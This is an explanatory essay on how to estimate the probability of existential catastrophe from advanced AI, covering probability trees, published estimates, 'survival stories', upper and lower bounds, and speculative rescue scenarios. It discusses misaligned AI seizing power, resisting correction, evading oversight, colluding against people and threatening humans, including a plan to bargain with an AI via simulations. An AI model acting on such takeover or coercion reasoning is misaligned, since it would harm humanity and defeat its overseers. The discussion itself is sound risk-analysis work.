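# How to treat unlikely scenarios when estimating existential risk from advanced AI

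## What is being estimated and why unlikely scenarios matter

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or control over its future. People who build AI, and many others who worry about it, often give a personal estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, informally called P(doom). The term began as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers, and became more widely known in 2023. It was widely covered in the news in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

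No one can estimate P(doom) from past cases, because there are none, so estimators have to reason through scenarios, which are described courses of events. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, described a catastrophe scenario in which a very capable AI system tricks a person into building a deadly virus and releasing it. A rescue scenario is an unlikely course of events that averts or undoes a catastrophe that was otherwise on its way. For example, a second AI system might expose the plot in time.

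Most individual scenarios in which advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, or in which something averts one, look improbable. Here, a scenario is unlikely if the estimator gives it a probability of a few per cent or less. There may be many unlikely scenarios of both kinds, and the final estimate depends on how the estimator treats them. The central question is whether the ones that avert catastrophe need to be counted as carefully as the ones that cause it, and how that would affect the estimate.

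### Which outcome?

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors is not extinction. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but can never rebuild enough of civilisation to have a viable future. Permanent disempowerment means that people permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. All three count as existential catastrophes, which is consistent with earlier work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who treated extinction as one of several kinds.

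Disempowerment could happen without an initial disaster, if people hand over one decision after another to automated systems until they have no realistic way to take them back. The more dramatic route is takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not humans then die. The usual worry is about misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want.

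Whether a scenario counts as avoiding the bad outcome depends on which outcome is being estimated. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over but keeps a few million people fed, healthy and permanently powerless because it has some slight regard for them. An estimate of extinction risk should count this as survival, while an estimate of existential catastrophe should count it as a catastrophe. Larsen's most optimistic scenario, as Scripps News describes it, is a less grim example. Countries reach a global agreement on AI development and humans start colonising space, but machines still take over at some unspecified later point. An extinction estimate might treat that as a success, but an estimate of existential catastrophe could do so only if humans kept a real say in what happened next.

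Permanence also complicates forecasts with deadlines. A forecast of extinction by 2050 can be settled in 2050, but a forecast of permanent loss of control is harder to settle because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never come. If AI systems take over in 2045 and people regain control in 2070, then by the strict definition no existential catastrophe happened by 2050. An estimator who considers only the years up to 2050 will leave out the recovery on which that answer depends.

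### A small probability tree

A probability tree is the usual way to keep these possibilities separate. In this example, which uses invented figures, the first fork is whether AI systems take over by 2050, which has a 20% chance. The figures at the second fork are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If there is a takeover, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies, a 30% chance that people survive but never regain power, and a 20% chance that they eventually win back control. If there is no takeover, there is a 1% chance that someone uses AI to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

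| Path | Working | Share | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, everyone dies | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, people live on powerless | 0.20 × 0.30 | 6% | No | Yes |
| Takeover, people win back control | 0.20 × 0.20 | 4% | No | No |
| No takeover, everyone dies by another route | 0.80 × 0.01 | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover, no catastrophe | 0.80 × 0.99 | 79.2% | No | No |

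The chance of extinction comes to 10.8% and the chance of existential catastrophe to 16.8%. Write T for takeover, E for existential catastrophe, and a vertical bar for "supposing that". The second total is then

P(E) = P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T) = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.168.

Sienicki and Sienicki set up their accounting the same way, but their first fork is a civilisation-scale catastrophe instead of a takeover. They warn against dropping the second term unless one is willing to assume it is zero. The invented tree has a small version of this problem, because it has no branch for people gradually giving up control without anyone seizing it.

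Two small changes show how much the estimates depend on the unlikely branches. First, suppose the estimator concludes that in half the cases where a takeover would have killed everyone, the AI instead spares people and keeps them powerless. This moves five percentage points from the first row to the second, so the chance of extinction falls from 10.8% to 5.8% while the chance of existential catastrophe stays the same.

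If an estimator using the original figures never thinks of people winning back control, the 20% for that branch will probably go to the two remaining branches. The chance of existential catastrophe then rises from 16.8% to 20.8%. The missing row had a share of only 4%, the sort of detail people leave out, but omitting it made the answer about a quarter larger.

### What people said in 2026

The public estimates lie very far apart, and part of the distance comes from people answering different questions.

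Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his personal view, not Anthropic's official position, according to the Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. He rated the risk from today's models as low, but was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising from systems that improve themselves.

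The same week, a BBC interviewer put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports his answer that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans within a decade. NDTV's longer account, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. A month earlier he had given CNN a range of 10–20%, for which Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports no time period, and had said that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess.

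Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading provider of AI processors, so he has a good deal to lose from public alarm. Later in September, he gave a much lower number than Hubinger, putting the chance that 2030 brings the end of the world at "0 per cent", as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026). Taken literally, the two numbers are compatible, because Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and all of his 10% could fall in the last six years. Huang does disagree with Hubinger, since he denies that the technology poses an extinction risk, but the numbers alone don't show this. Marcus's denial in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) also concerns 2030, so it too could be compatible with Hubinger's estimate.

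Others go higher or give no number. Scribner reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and from the AI researcher Yann LeCun only the remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. LeCun later told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, and specifies that he means only extinction. Researchers' survey answers also vary widely. In one survey cited by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment.

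The outcome or period in an estimate can easily change when others repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later describes AI destroying us "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. The L.A. Times made a similar mistake in the summary above its own report, changing the period to "this decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25% for a civilisational catastrophe, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) wrongly presents that range and Hinton's and Hubinger's figures for extinction as "different numbers on the same claim". Sometimes the original statement is vague. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential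 of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asks which outcomes those would be.

### Thirty ways to be killed, none to be saved

Suppose two people are estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2050. They agree on a main argument, which leads both to an estimate of 10%. Each then considers what that argument leaves out.

The first estimator is good at imagining disasters. She lists thirty unlikely ways for things to go wrong in the futures that the main argument counts as safe, and gives each of them half a per cent of those futures. If none overlap, together they turn 15% of the safe 90% into catastrophes, which adds 13.5 percentage points and raises her estimate from 10% to 23.5%. She doesn't think to look for unlikely ways that catastrophe could be averted. The second estimator looks only for those. He lists thirty, gives each half a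 per cent of the futures headed for catastrophe, and so removes 15% of the original 10%, which lowers his estimate to 8.5%.

Her figure is nearly three times his because they happened to think of different scenarios. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and they have the same evidence. Someone who wrote down both lists would arrive at 22%, which is close to her answer only because the starting point was low. Had the main argument given 90%, her thirty disasters would have added only 1.5 points, and his thirty rescues would have subtracted 13.5. Pessimists therefore make a larger error by forgetting rescues than by forgetting disasters, and the reverse is true of optimists.

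In the public debate, too, someone who hears only one expert could come away with a lopsided list of the ways an AI attack might succeed or fail. Hinton named engineered viruses and cyberattacks to the BBC and added, in NDTV Profit's account, that an AI set on removing humanity would have countless other ways to do it. He gave no probabilities for these. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, described to CNN how an attempt could fail. He said that to make a working pathogen, the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right, and one mistake ruins the whole attempt. His point concerns only that route, and a far more capable system might manage it better.

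*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, do not come from any validated model or method. Without one, an estimate can depend even more on which scenarios happened to come to mind. Gowers calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. In the example above, just one of the thirty disasters accounts for more than four times that much probability.

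The natural advice to both estimators is to treat the two sides alike. They could do this in several ways, such as listing equally many scenarios on each side or holding each scenario to the same standard of evidence, and these methods can produce different risk estimates.

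## Listing the ways to catastrophe and the ways to survive

Before treating the ways to catastrophe and the ways to survive alike, an estimator has to decide which to list first. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI risk usually assume that humanity survives and then look for things that could go wrong. An estimator can instead assume that powerful AI destroys humanity and look for things that could prevent it.

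A catastrophe-first list is usually a chain of steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) counted 14 versions of one such chain from 12 speakers. In that chain, AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. They adopt subgoals such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so a sufficiently capable system pushes humanity aside. An estimator can give each step a probability and multiply them, as Joseph Carlsmith did with six premises in 2022.

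If there are several routes to catastrophe, the estimator adds them up, and has to avoid counting the same future twice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with a formula for two routes:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. People survive a takeover safely only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. p₃ is the chance that it is not well aligned, and p₄ is the chance that it is not corrigible. The factor (1 − p₃) counts the second failure only in futures that escaped the first. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives 17.6%, compared with 20% without that factor.

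### Four reasons humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They take a simple argument for doom, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and ask how it could fail. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
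- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

The time frame is a few thousand years, which makes each survival story much harder to believe. A technical plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of roughly human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might be dangerous enough. Slow progress for a few decades would only postpone the problem.

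A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each developer would gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible ways to bring about a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But an accident big enough to persuade everyone is much less likely than a small one, which is likely but would change few minds. They also admit that none of their historical examples has held a technology back for a thousand years.

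Alignment requires less than the word suggests, since an AI system that cared only about abstruse mathematics, or that flew off to explore space, would leave humanity alive. But most goals take resources that people also want, and a system may resist people's attempts to control it. Developers would also have no reason to stop once they had built an indifferent system, and if their best one left the planet, they would go back to work on one that stayed.

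The long time frame lowers the odds of success most for oversight, because small yearly risks add up. With an illustrative 0.1% chance of disastrous failure each year, oversight would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also expect the yearly risk to fluctuate, rising whenever a new capability arrives before the safety methods for it. Someone estimating the risk by 2050 could reasonably give oversight and both plateaus much better odds than Cappelen and colleagues do.

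*Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues' case against alignment does not show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. In their reply to critics, they agree that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals often coexist. But countries deter each other partly because their strength is comparable, and humanity may have no way to deter a system vastly more powerful than itself.

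### Multiplying the failures

If these four stories are the only ways to survive, doom requires all four to fail. Write T, C, A and O for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and each tails leads to the next toss. They apply the formula to five imaginary estimators, who each give every story a chance of success, assuming that the earlier stories have failed.

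| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

For the alignment fan, the failure chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.216. The other four totals are also correct, but the surrounding text in the published article contains two mistakes. One concerns a hesitant pessimist who gives every story a chance between 5% and 25%. The article puts the resulting P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower end should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. A figure of 24% would need a 30% chance for each story.

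The article also incorrectly states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio of their probabilities of doom, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. The optimist's probability of survival is 99.99%, only about 2.9 times the pessimist's 34.39%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, for example at least 5%. They argue that even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, staying below 5% would require a 75% chance of being saved by alignment or oversight, which they consider a strong commitment. But two safeguards with a 50% chance each provide exactly 75%, so their conclusion depends on 50% each being too optimistic and on there being no fifth way to survive.

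### When one safeguard depends on another

The formula requires the probability that each safeguard works given that the earlier ones have failed, but it is easy to use the safeguard's overall probability of working by mistake. For example, *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) points out that people would probably use AI to monitor AI, and if alignment has failed, they can't trust the monitors.

Grossi starts with the moderate optimist's 50% for everything and splits oversight's chance of success equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the second kind can work, so oversight's chance of success drops to 25% and P(doom) becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase (33% is the rise divided by the new figure). He then counts a ban on research as a crude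 method of oversight too, which leaves oversight with only a third of its original 50% chance and brings P(doom) to about 10.4%.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Grossi divides the probability equally using the principle of indifference, which treats options as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. He admits that this principle is controversial. He also assumes that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, this assumption would already give AI-based oversight a 50% chance, twice the figure in his calculation. An estimator who already had a world full of misaligned AI in mind when choosing 50% for oversight would also have no reason to correct that estimate.

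Still, the general worry is sound, and it applies to more than oversight that uses AI. Grossi imagines an attempted ban that cuts off research funding but fails to stop a powerful AI from emerging, mostly by improving itself. By then people's methods of control are out of date, and the AI may treat humanity as a threat because people tried to prevent its existence. Successful safety measures can also do harm. Cappelen and colleagues describe a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. No ban follows because there was no disaster to alarm people, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

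### Many AI systems keeping each other in check

Leaving out a survival story makes the survival-story estimate too high, whereas dependence between stories can make it too low. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, proposes a story that fits none of the four categories well. In it, many superhuman AI systems exist, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, call a future with several of them "multipolar" and a future shaped by just one "unipolar".

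In Dung's scenario, AI keeps getting more powerful, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody can switch it off, yet people survive. He suggests that the reason is similar to why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. No individual has the means, and large groups that wanted to cause one would find it hard to coordinate.

Cappelen and colleagues had briefly mentioned such a stalemate as an extreme case of oversight, in the same paragraph as rescue by God, aliens or a simulator. In their reply they accept it as a fifth survival story, but the version they discuss has aligned systems restraining misaligned ones, which is much more favorable to humans than a world in which every system is misaligned.

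One simple argument is that many systems would be safer than one. Suppose that a superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of being aligned (an invented figure). If there is only one system, humanity has a 20% chance of survival. If there are many, about a fifth of them are aligned, and if all the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get about a fifth of the world's resources, which is enough for humanity to live on. Most people would prefer this to a 20% chance of getting all the resources.

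Cappelen and colleagues raise three weak points in their own argument. The systems might fight, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the others, and alignment might make a system less capable and so weaken its bargaining position. The argument also needs alignment to vary from system to system, but if every developer used the same flawed training method, all the systems could be misaligned together. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that misaligned systems could collude against people, or that rivalry might itself cause the catastrophe if one system attacked people first to gain an advantage over another.

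Economic incentives might keep people alive even if every AI system were misaligned. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that doesn't care about human welfare but wants what people produce. If people can flee to a rival AI, taking too much drives them away and cuts the first AI's future income. If they can't flee, a sufficiently patient AI still has reason to leave them productive, as a rational autocrat would. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance.

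All three incentives depend on people producing something the AI can't get more easily without them, which is a strong assumption about a superintelligence. People are also worse off in each successive case, and permanent life under an AI autocrat counts as survival only when estimating the risk of extinction.

Adding a fifth story to the formula means multiplying by its chance of failure. If a multipolar stalemate has a 10% chance of preventing doom once the other four stories have failed, the pessimist's figure falls from 65.61% to 59.05%, and the moderate optimist's from 6.25% to about 5.6%. The stalemate would need a 40% chance to bring Grossi's 10.4% back down to 6.25%.

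### An upper and a lower bound

Dung sees the multipolar story as an example of a general problem. The survival-story method counts every future outside its list as doom, so the estimate is too high if the list omits a way to survive. The catastrophe-first method has the opposite problem, because it counts unlisted futures as safe and gives too low an estimate if it omits a way to be destroyed. He proposes using both, with the survival stories giving an upper bound and the catastrophe scenarios a lower bound.

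Every possible future is a listed catastrophe, an unlisted catastrophe, a listed survival or an unlisted survival. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at least the total for the listed catastrophes and at most 100% minus the total for the listed survivals. If the listed catastrophes total 12% and the listed survivals 70%, the probability of catastrophe is between 12% and 30%. The 18-point gap is the combined probability of the unlisted catastrophes and unlisted survivals. Adding a survival scenario called "everything else" wouldn't close the gap because, as Dung and Grossi both argue, nobody can sensibly assign a probability to scenarios they have no idea about.

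Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the method, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but no one has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

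The bounds also fail if the numbers for the listed items are wrong. Suppose the alignment fan's figures are correct and complete, so that the true chance of doom is 21.6%. If she had given alignment 80% instead of 50%, her "upper bound" would have been 8.6%, far below the true figure. For the lower bound, thirty separate catastrophe scenarios at 0.5% each add up to 15%, but the total should be 3% if each really deserves 0.1%. Dung expects that examining more and more concrete scenarios will make estimates increasingly precise, but this is true only if people can judge each scenario well.

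Double counting can also push the lower bound above the true risk. An estimator who lists "AI tricks someone into releasing a virus" and "AI causes an engineered pandemic" as separate catastrophes counts some futures twice. Dung's remedy is to estimate each scenario assuming that the earlier ones on the list haven't happened, as the factor (1 − p₃) does in the formula for two routes.

Both lists must also concern the same outcome. Cappelen and colleagues count as doom extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but they don't count AI systems holding political power while leaving people free in their private lives. Such rule would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain a say over their future, so the survival-story figure may be too low to be an upper bound on existential risk. A catastrophe can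 also occur when AI is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a few people with a near-monopoly on aligned AI might hold far more power than any present technology could give them. Anyone who counts every aligned future as survival will also count futures in which such a group rules forever.

Lower and upper bounds on the risk can sometimes be combined even if they cover different periods. If the lower bound covers the years to 2050 and the upper bound covers the next few thousand years, the risk for either period lies between them, though the bounds are loose. Swapping the periods can put the lower bound above the upper one even when both are correct.

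If both lists cover the same outcome and period, their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Suppose someone's listed catastrophes total 35% and their listed ways to survive total 75%. The first list puts the risk at 35% or more, while the second puts it at 25% or less. Together they total 110%, so at least one probability is too high or some future appears twice. This test doesn't show where the mistake is, and passing it is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, since two badly judged lists can easily total less than 100%.

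Listing the ways to catastrophe and survival is most useful for testing extreme estimates. A single catastrophe scenario with a probability of one in a thousand would contradict the strong optimist's 0.01%, and a single way of surviving with the same probability would contradict Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

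## Judging individual rescue and disaster scenarios

Both bounds depend on how well someone judges each scenario, and the unlikely rescues are among the hardest to judge. Most of them begin after a takeover, so if takeover has a 4% chance, even a rescue that works half the time changes the outcome in only 2% of futures. Most rescues also have a mirror scenario, in which the same kind of cause has the opposite effect. For example, aliens might save people from an AI, but they might also attack people.

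### A misaligned AI that cares a little

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in 2025 that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that on average about half of the people then alive would die.

Greenblatt argues that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. An AI with no reason to spare them would probably kill them as a by-product of covering the Earth with industry. Moving them into shelters first would probably delay that industry by less than a month, and the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight motive might therefore be enough for the AI to save them. It might care a little about people, or someone else with power, such as aliens it meets later, might compensate it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt relies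 somewhat more on compensation than on kindness.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive saves people from the industrial expansion. After allowing for stronger motives, AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and disasters with some survivors, he puts the chance of extinction from expansion at 15%. He adds about 5% for AIs that kill everyone to win or keep power and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent, and rounds the total to 25%.

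The 85% estimate matters most, but Greenblatt has no data for it and describes the whole topic as very speculative. If it were 40%, the 70% estimate would fall to 32%.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that an AI's weak preferences about people would probably get distorted, and that the AI would probably like something else better than people as they are now. He also doubted that payment was as likely as Greenblatt thought. A sale to aliens is a rather specific scenario, and he expects most versions of it to include a step that people would call death. For instance, the AI might keep only recordings of people's brains, and aliens might use them to revive those people billions of years later.

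An AI that slightly prefers to keep people alive may also give up nothing to do so. A collector who loves coins and mildly likes stamps may never buy a stamp, however rich she gets. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year's delay in colonising space puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. An AI that reserved a fixed, tiny share of its resources for people could easily accept a year's delay, but one that simply compared humanity with three galaxies might prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt thinks the more generous attitude is fairly natural, since even people who try to maximise the good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

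The evidence on whether an AI would spare humans comes mostly from how people treat weaker creatures, and it is mixed. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around, although no longer economically useful, because some people enjoy having them. But he adds that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in that way. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues more hopefully that the species people now drive to extinction are the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up a similar attitude.

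A commenter on that post answered with Yudkowsky's comparison of an AI building solar collectors around the sun to a billionaire. Leaving Earth its sunlight would be like giving up a few dollars, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. Others replied that there is a good deal of philanthropy, and that humanity as a whole is a more conspicuous cause than any one person.

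### Care that goes wrong

Besides caring about humans only slightly, an AI might care about them in a slightly wrong way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several versions of this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online resource for their book. An AI might want free people to get what they want, and grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge as faithfully as their love. It might govern forever by the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

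They argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove agonising parasites from it if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make what it saw as improvements. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that valued people as curiosities or historical relics would probably treat them horribly.

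The same kind of training could produce the good version or the bad one. People mostly write about human survival as a good thing, which is some reason to expect the good version. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training data mentions. If it did, they think it would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven unless something biased it towards the things people like. They also expect few such preferences to last once the AI starts to reflect on and change itself. No one has yet observed an AI rebuild itself into a superintelligence, so neither side has a real example to cite.

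People survive in most of their examples, so the examples are better evidence that people wouldn't have good lives than that they wouldn't survive. All of the examples are existential catastrophes, but an estimate of existential risk wouldn't distinguish a dull captivity from one that is worse than death. Greenblatt's figures partly capture this difference, because he counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into something they would consider as bad as death.

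### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity succeeds in aligning superintelligence, it should later run many simulations of worlds like ours on the verge of building AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over. If that AI leaves the simulated people free and binds itself not to harm them for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a computer to run on. The AI has to bind itself before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

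A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth would then have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and gives the simulation a probability q. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare them if

10q > 1 − q

which holds whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators could change this threshold by offering more planets, and could raise q by running more simulations.

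Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), written for an unfriendly AI to read, includes it among several selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity. The idea is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. People in worlds where alignment succeeded give something up to benefit people in worlds where it failed.

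Matolcsi lists several ways the plan could fail. There might be too many possible simulators with different wishes, or the AI might have goals so repugnant that no decent simulator would reward it. The AI might also ignore speculative arguments and take Earth. The deal would do little to prevent mass killing during the takeover, because an AI competing for the whole universe would accept a smaller reward in exchange for a better chance of winning.

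Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, added that nobody alive today can bind their descendants to pay. A child can promise to spend all his adult income on comic books, but the adult will ignore it. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money.

### Can the survivors afford it?

Soares's main objection was that too few worlds would survive to provide for the others. The objection relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail, rather than believing that 20% succeed. If success requires 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving share is 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 40 billion trillion. Soares calculated that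 these survivors could hardly buy a single star for the others even if they gave up everything they had.

Whether this rescue is feasible depends heavily on s, the share of branches that survive. To get an AI that values all planets equally to leave people one planet in every doomed branch, each surviving branch has to give the AI at least (1 − s)/s planets. If s is 20%, that is four planets. If s is one in ten billion, it is about ten billion planets, which a civilisation with whole galaxies could still spare. But if sparing people also delays the AI by a year, and the AI loses one part in five billion of the universe as a result, each surviving branch would have to give up about twice everything it could reach. The rescue is therefore least useful to people who are most pessimistic about alignment, even though they need it most.

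Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that a share as small as 1 in 2⁷⁵ is hard to reconcile with Soares's choice to work on AI safety. A single quantum event decades ago could have changed who was born. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, a few such events must be able to change the outcome in far more than 1 in 2⁷⁵ of the branches. Soares agreed that branches that split off earlier have much better odds, but he thought people in those branches would have many more doomed worlds to save and less reason to choose ours.

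Soares also argued that the survivors couldn't work out which doomed civilisations had existed, and would waste most of their resources on imaginary ones. He withdrew this argument after discussing a possible bet with Matolcsi. The survivors could instead look for a real species nearby that was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as their sample. Soares still thinks the plan amounts to an AI selling people to aliens, and that the result would be weird rather than nice. But he accepted that the share of aliens who would act out of contractual obligation is not vanishingly small.

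Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that the plan can be mirrored, since an AI that has wiped out humanity can also run simulations to reassure its younger self that killing people carries no penalty. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources, so the real contest is over how much each side offers. Many people would give up several planets to save Earth, but an AI that values only the number of planets it gets would end up with fewer if it outbid them.

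The other mirror scenario involves threats instead of trade. Soares expects a sane AI to ignore threats, and Matolcsi rejects them on moral grounds, so even an uncooperative AI in the plan may get a computer to run on. But an AI could also threaten people. If a civilisation were known to give up resources to save doomed worlds, an AI might create suffering people and demand a ransom for them. Matolcsi admits that this kind of trade could be frightening if nobody works out how to handle blackmail.

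Rescue may be the likelier result here, because descendants of people like us would have a motive to pay for human lives, and it is hard to name anyone with an equally strong motive to pay for human deaths. How much likelier depends on the surviving share and on how an AI would reason, both of which are unknown. Matolcsi concludes only that the argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

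### God, aliens and simulators

Cappelen and colleagues mention a more direct kind of rescue, in which God, aliens or the operators of a simulation might be watching the development of AI and might step in once it became too powerful. They treat this as an unlikely special case of oversight that avoids the problems of human oversight. The rescuer would have to exist, know what is happening, be stronger than the AI and want to help. It would also need a reason to act now after not stopping earlier disasters.

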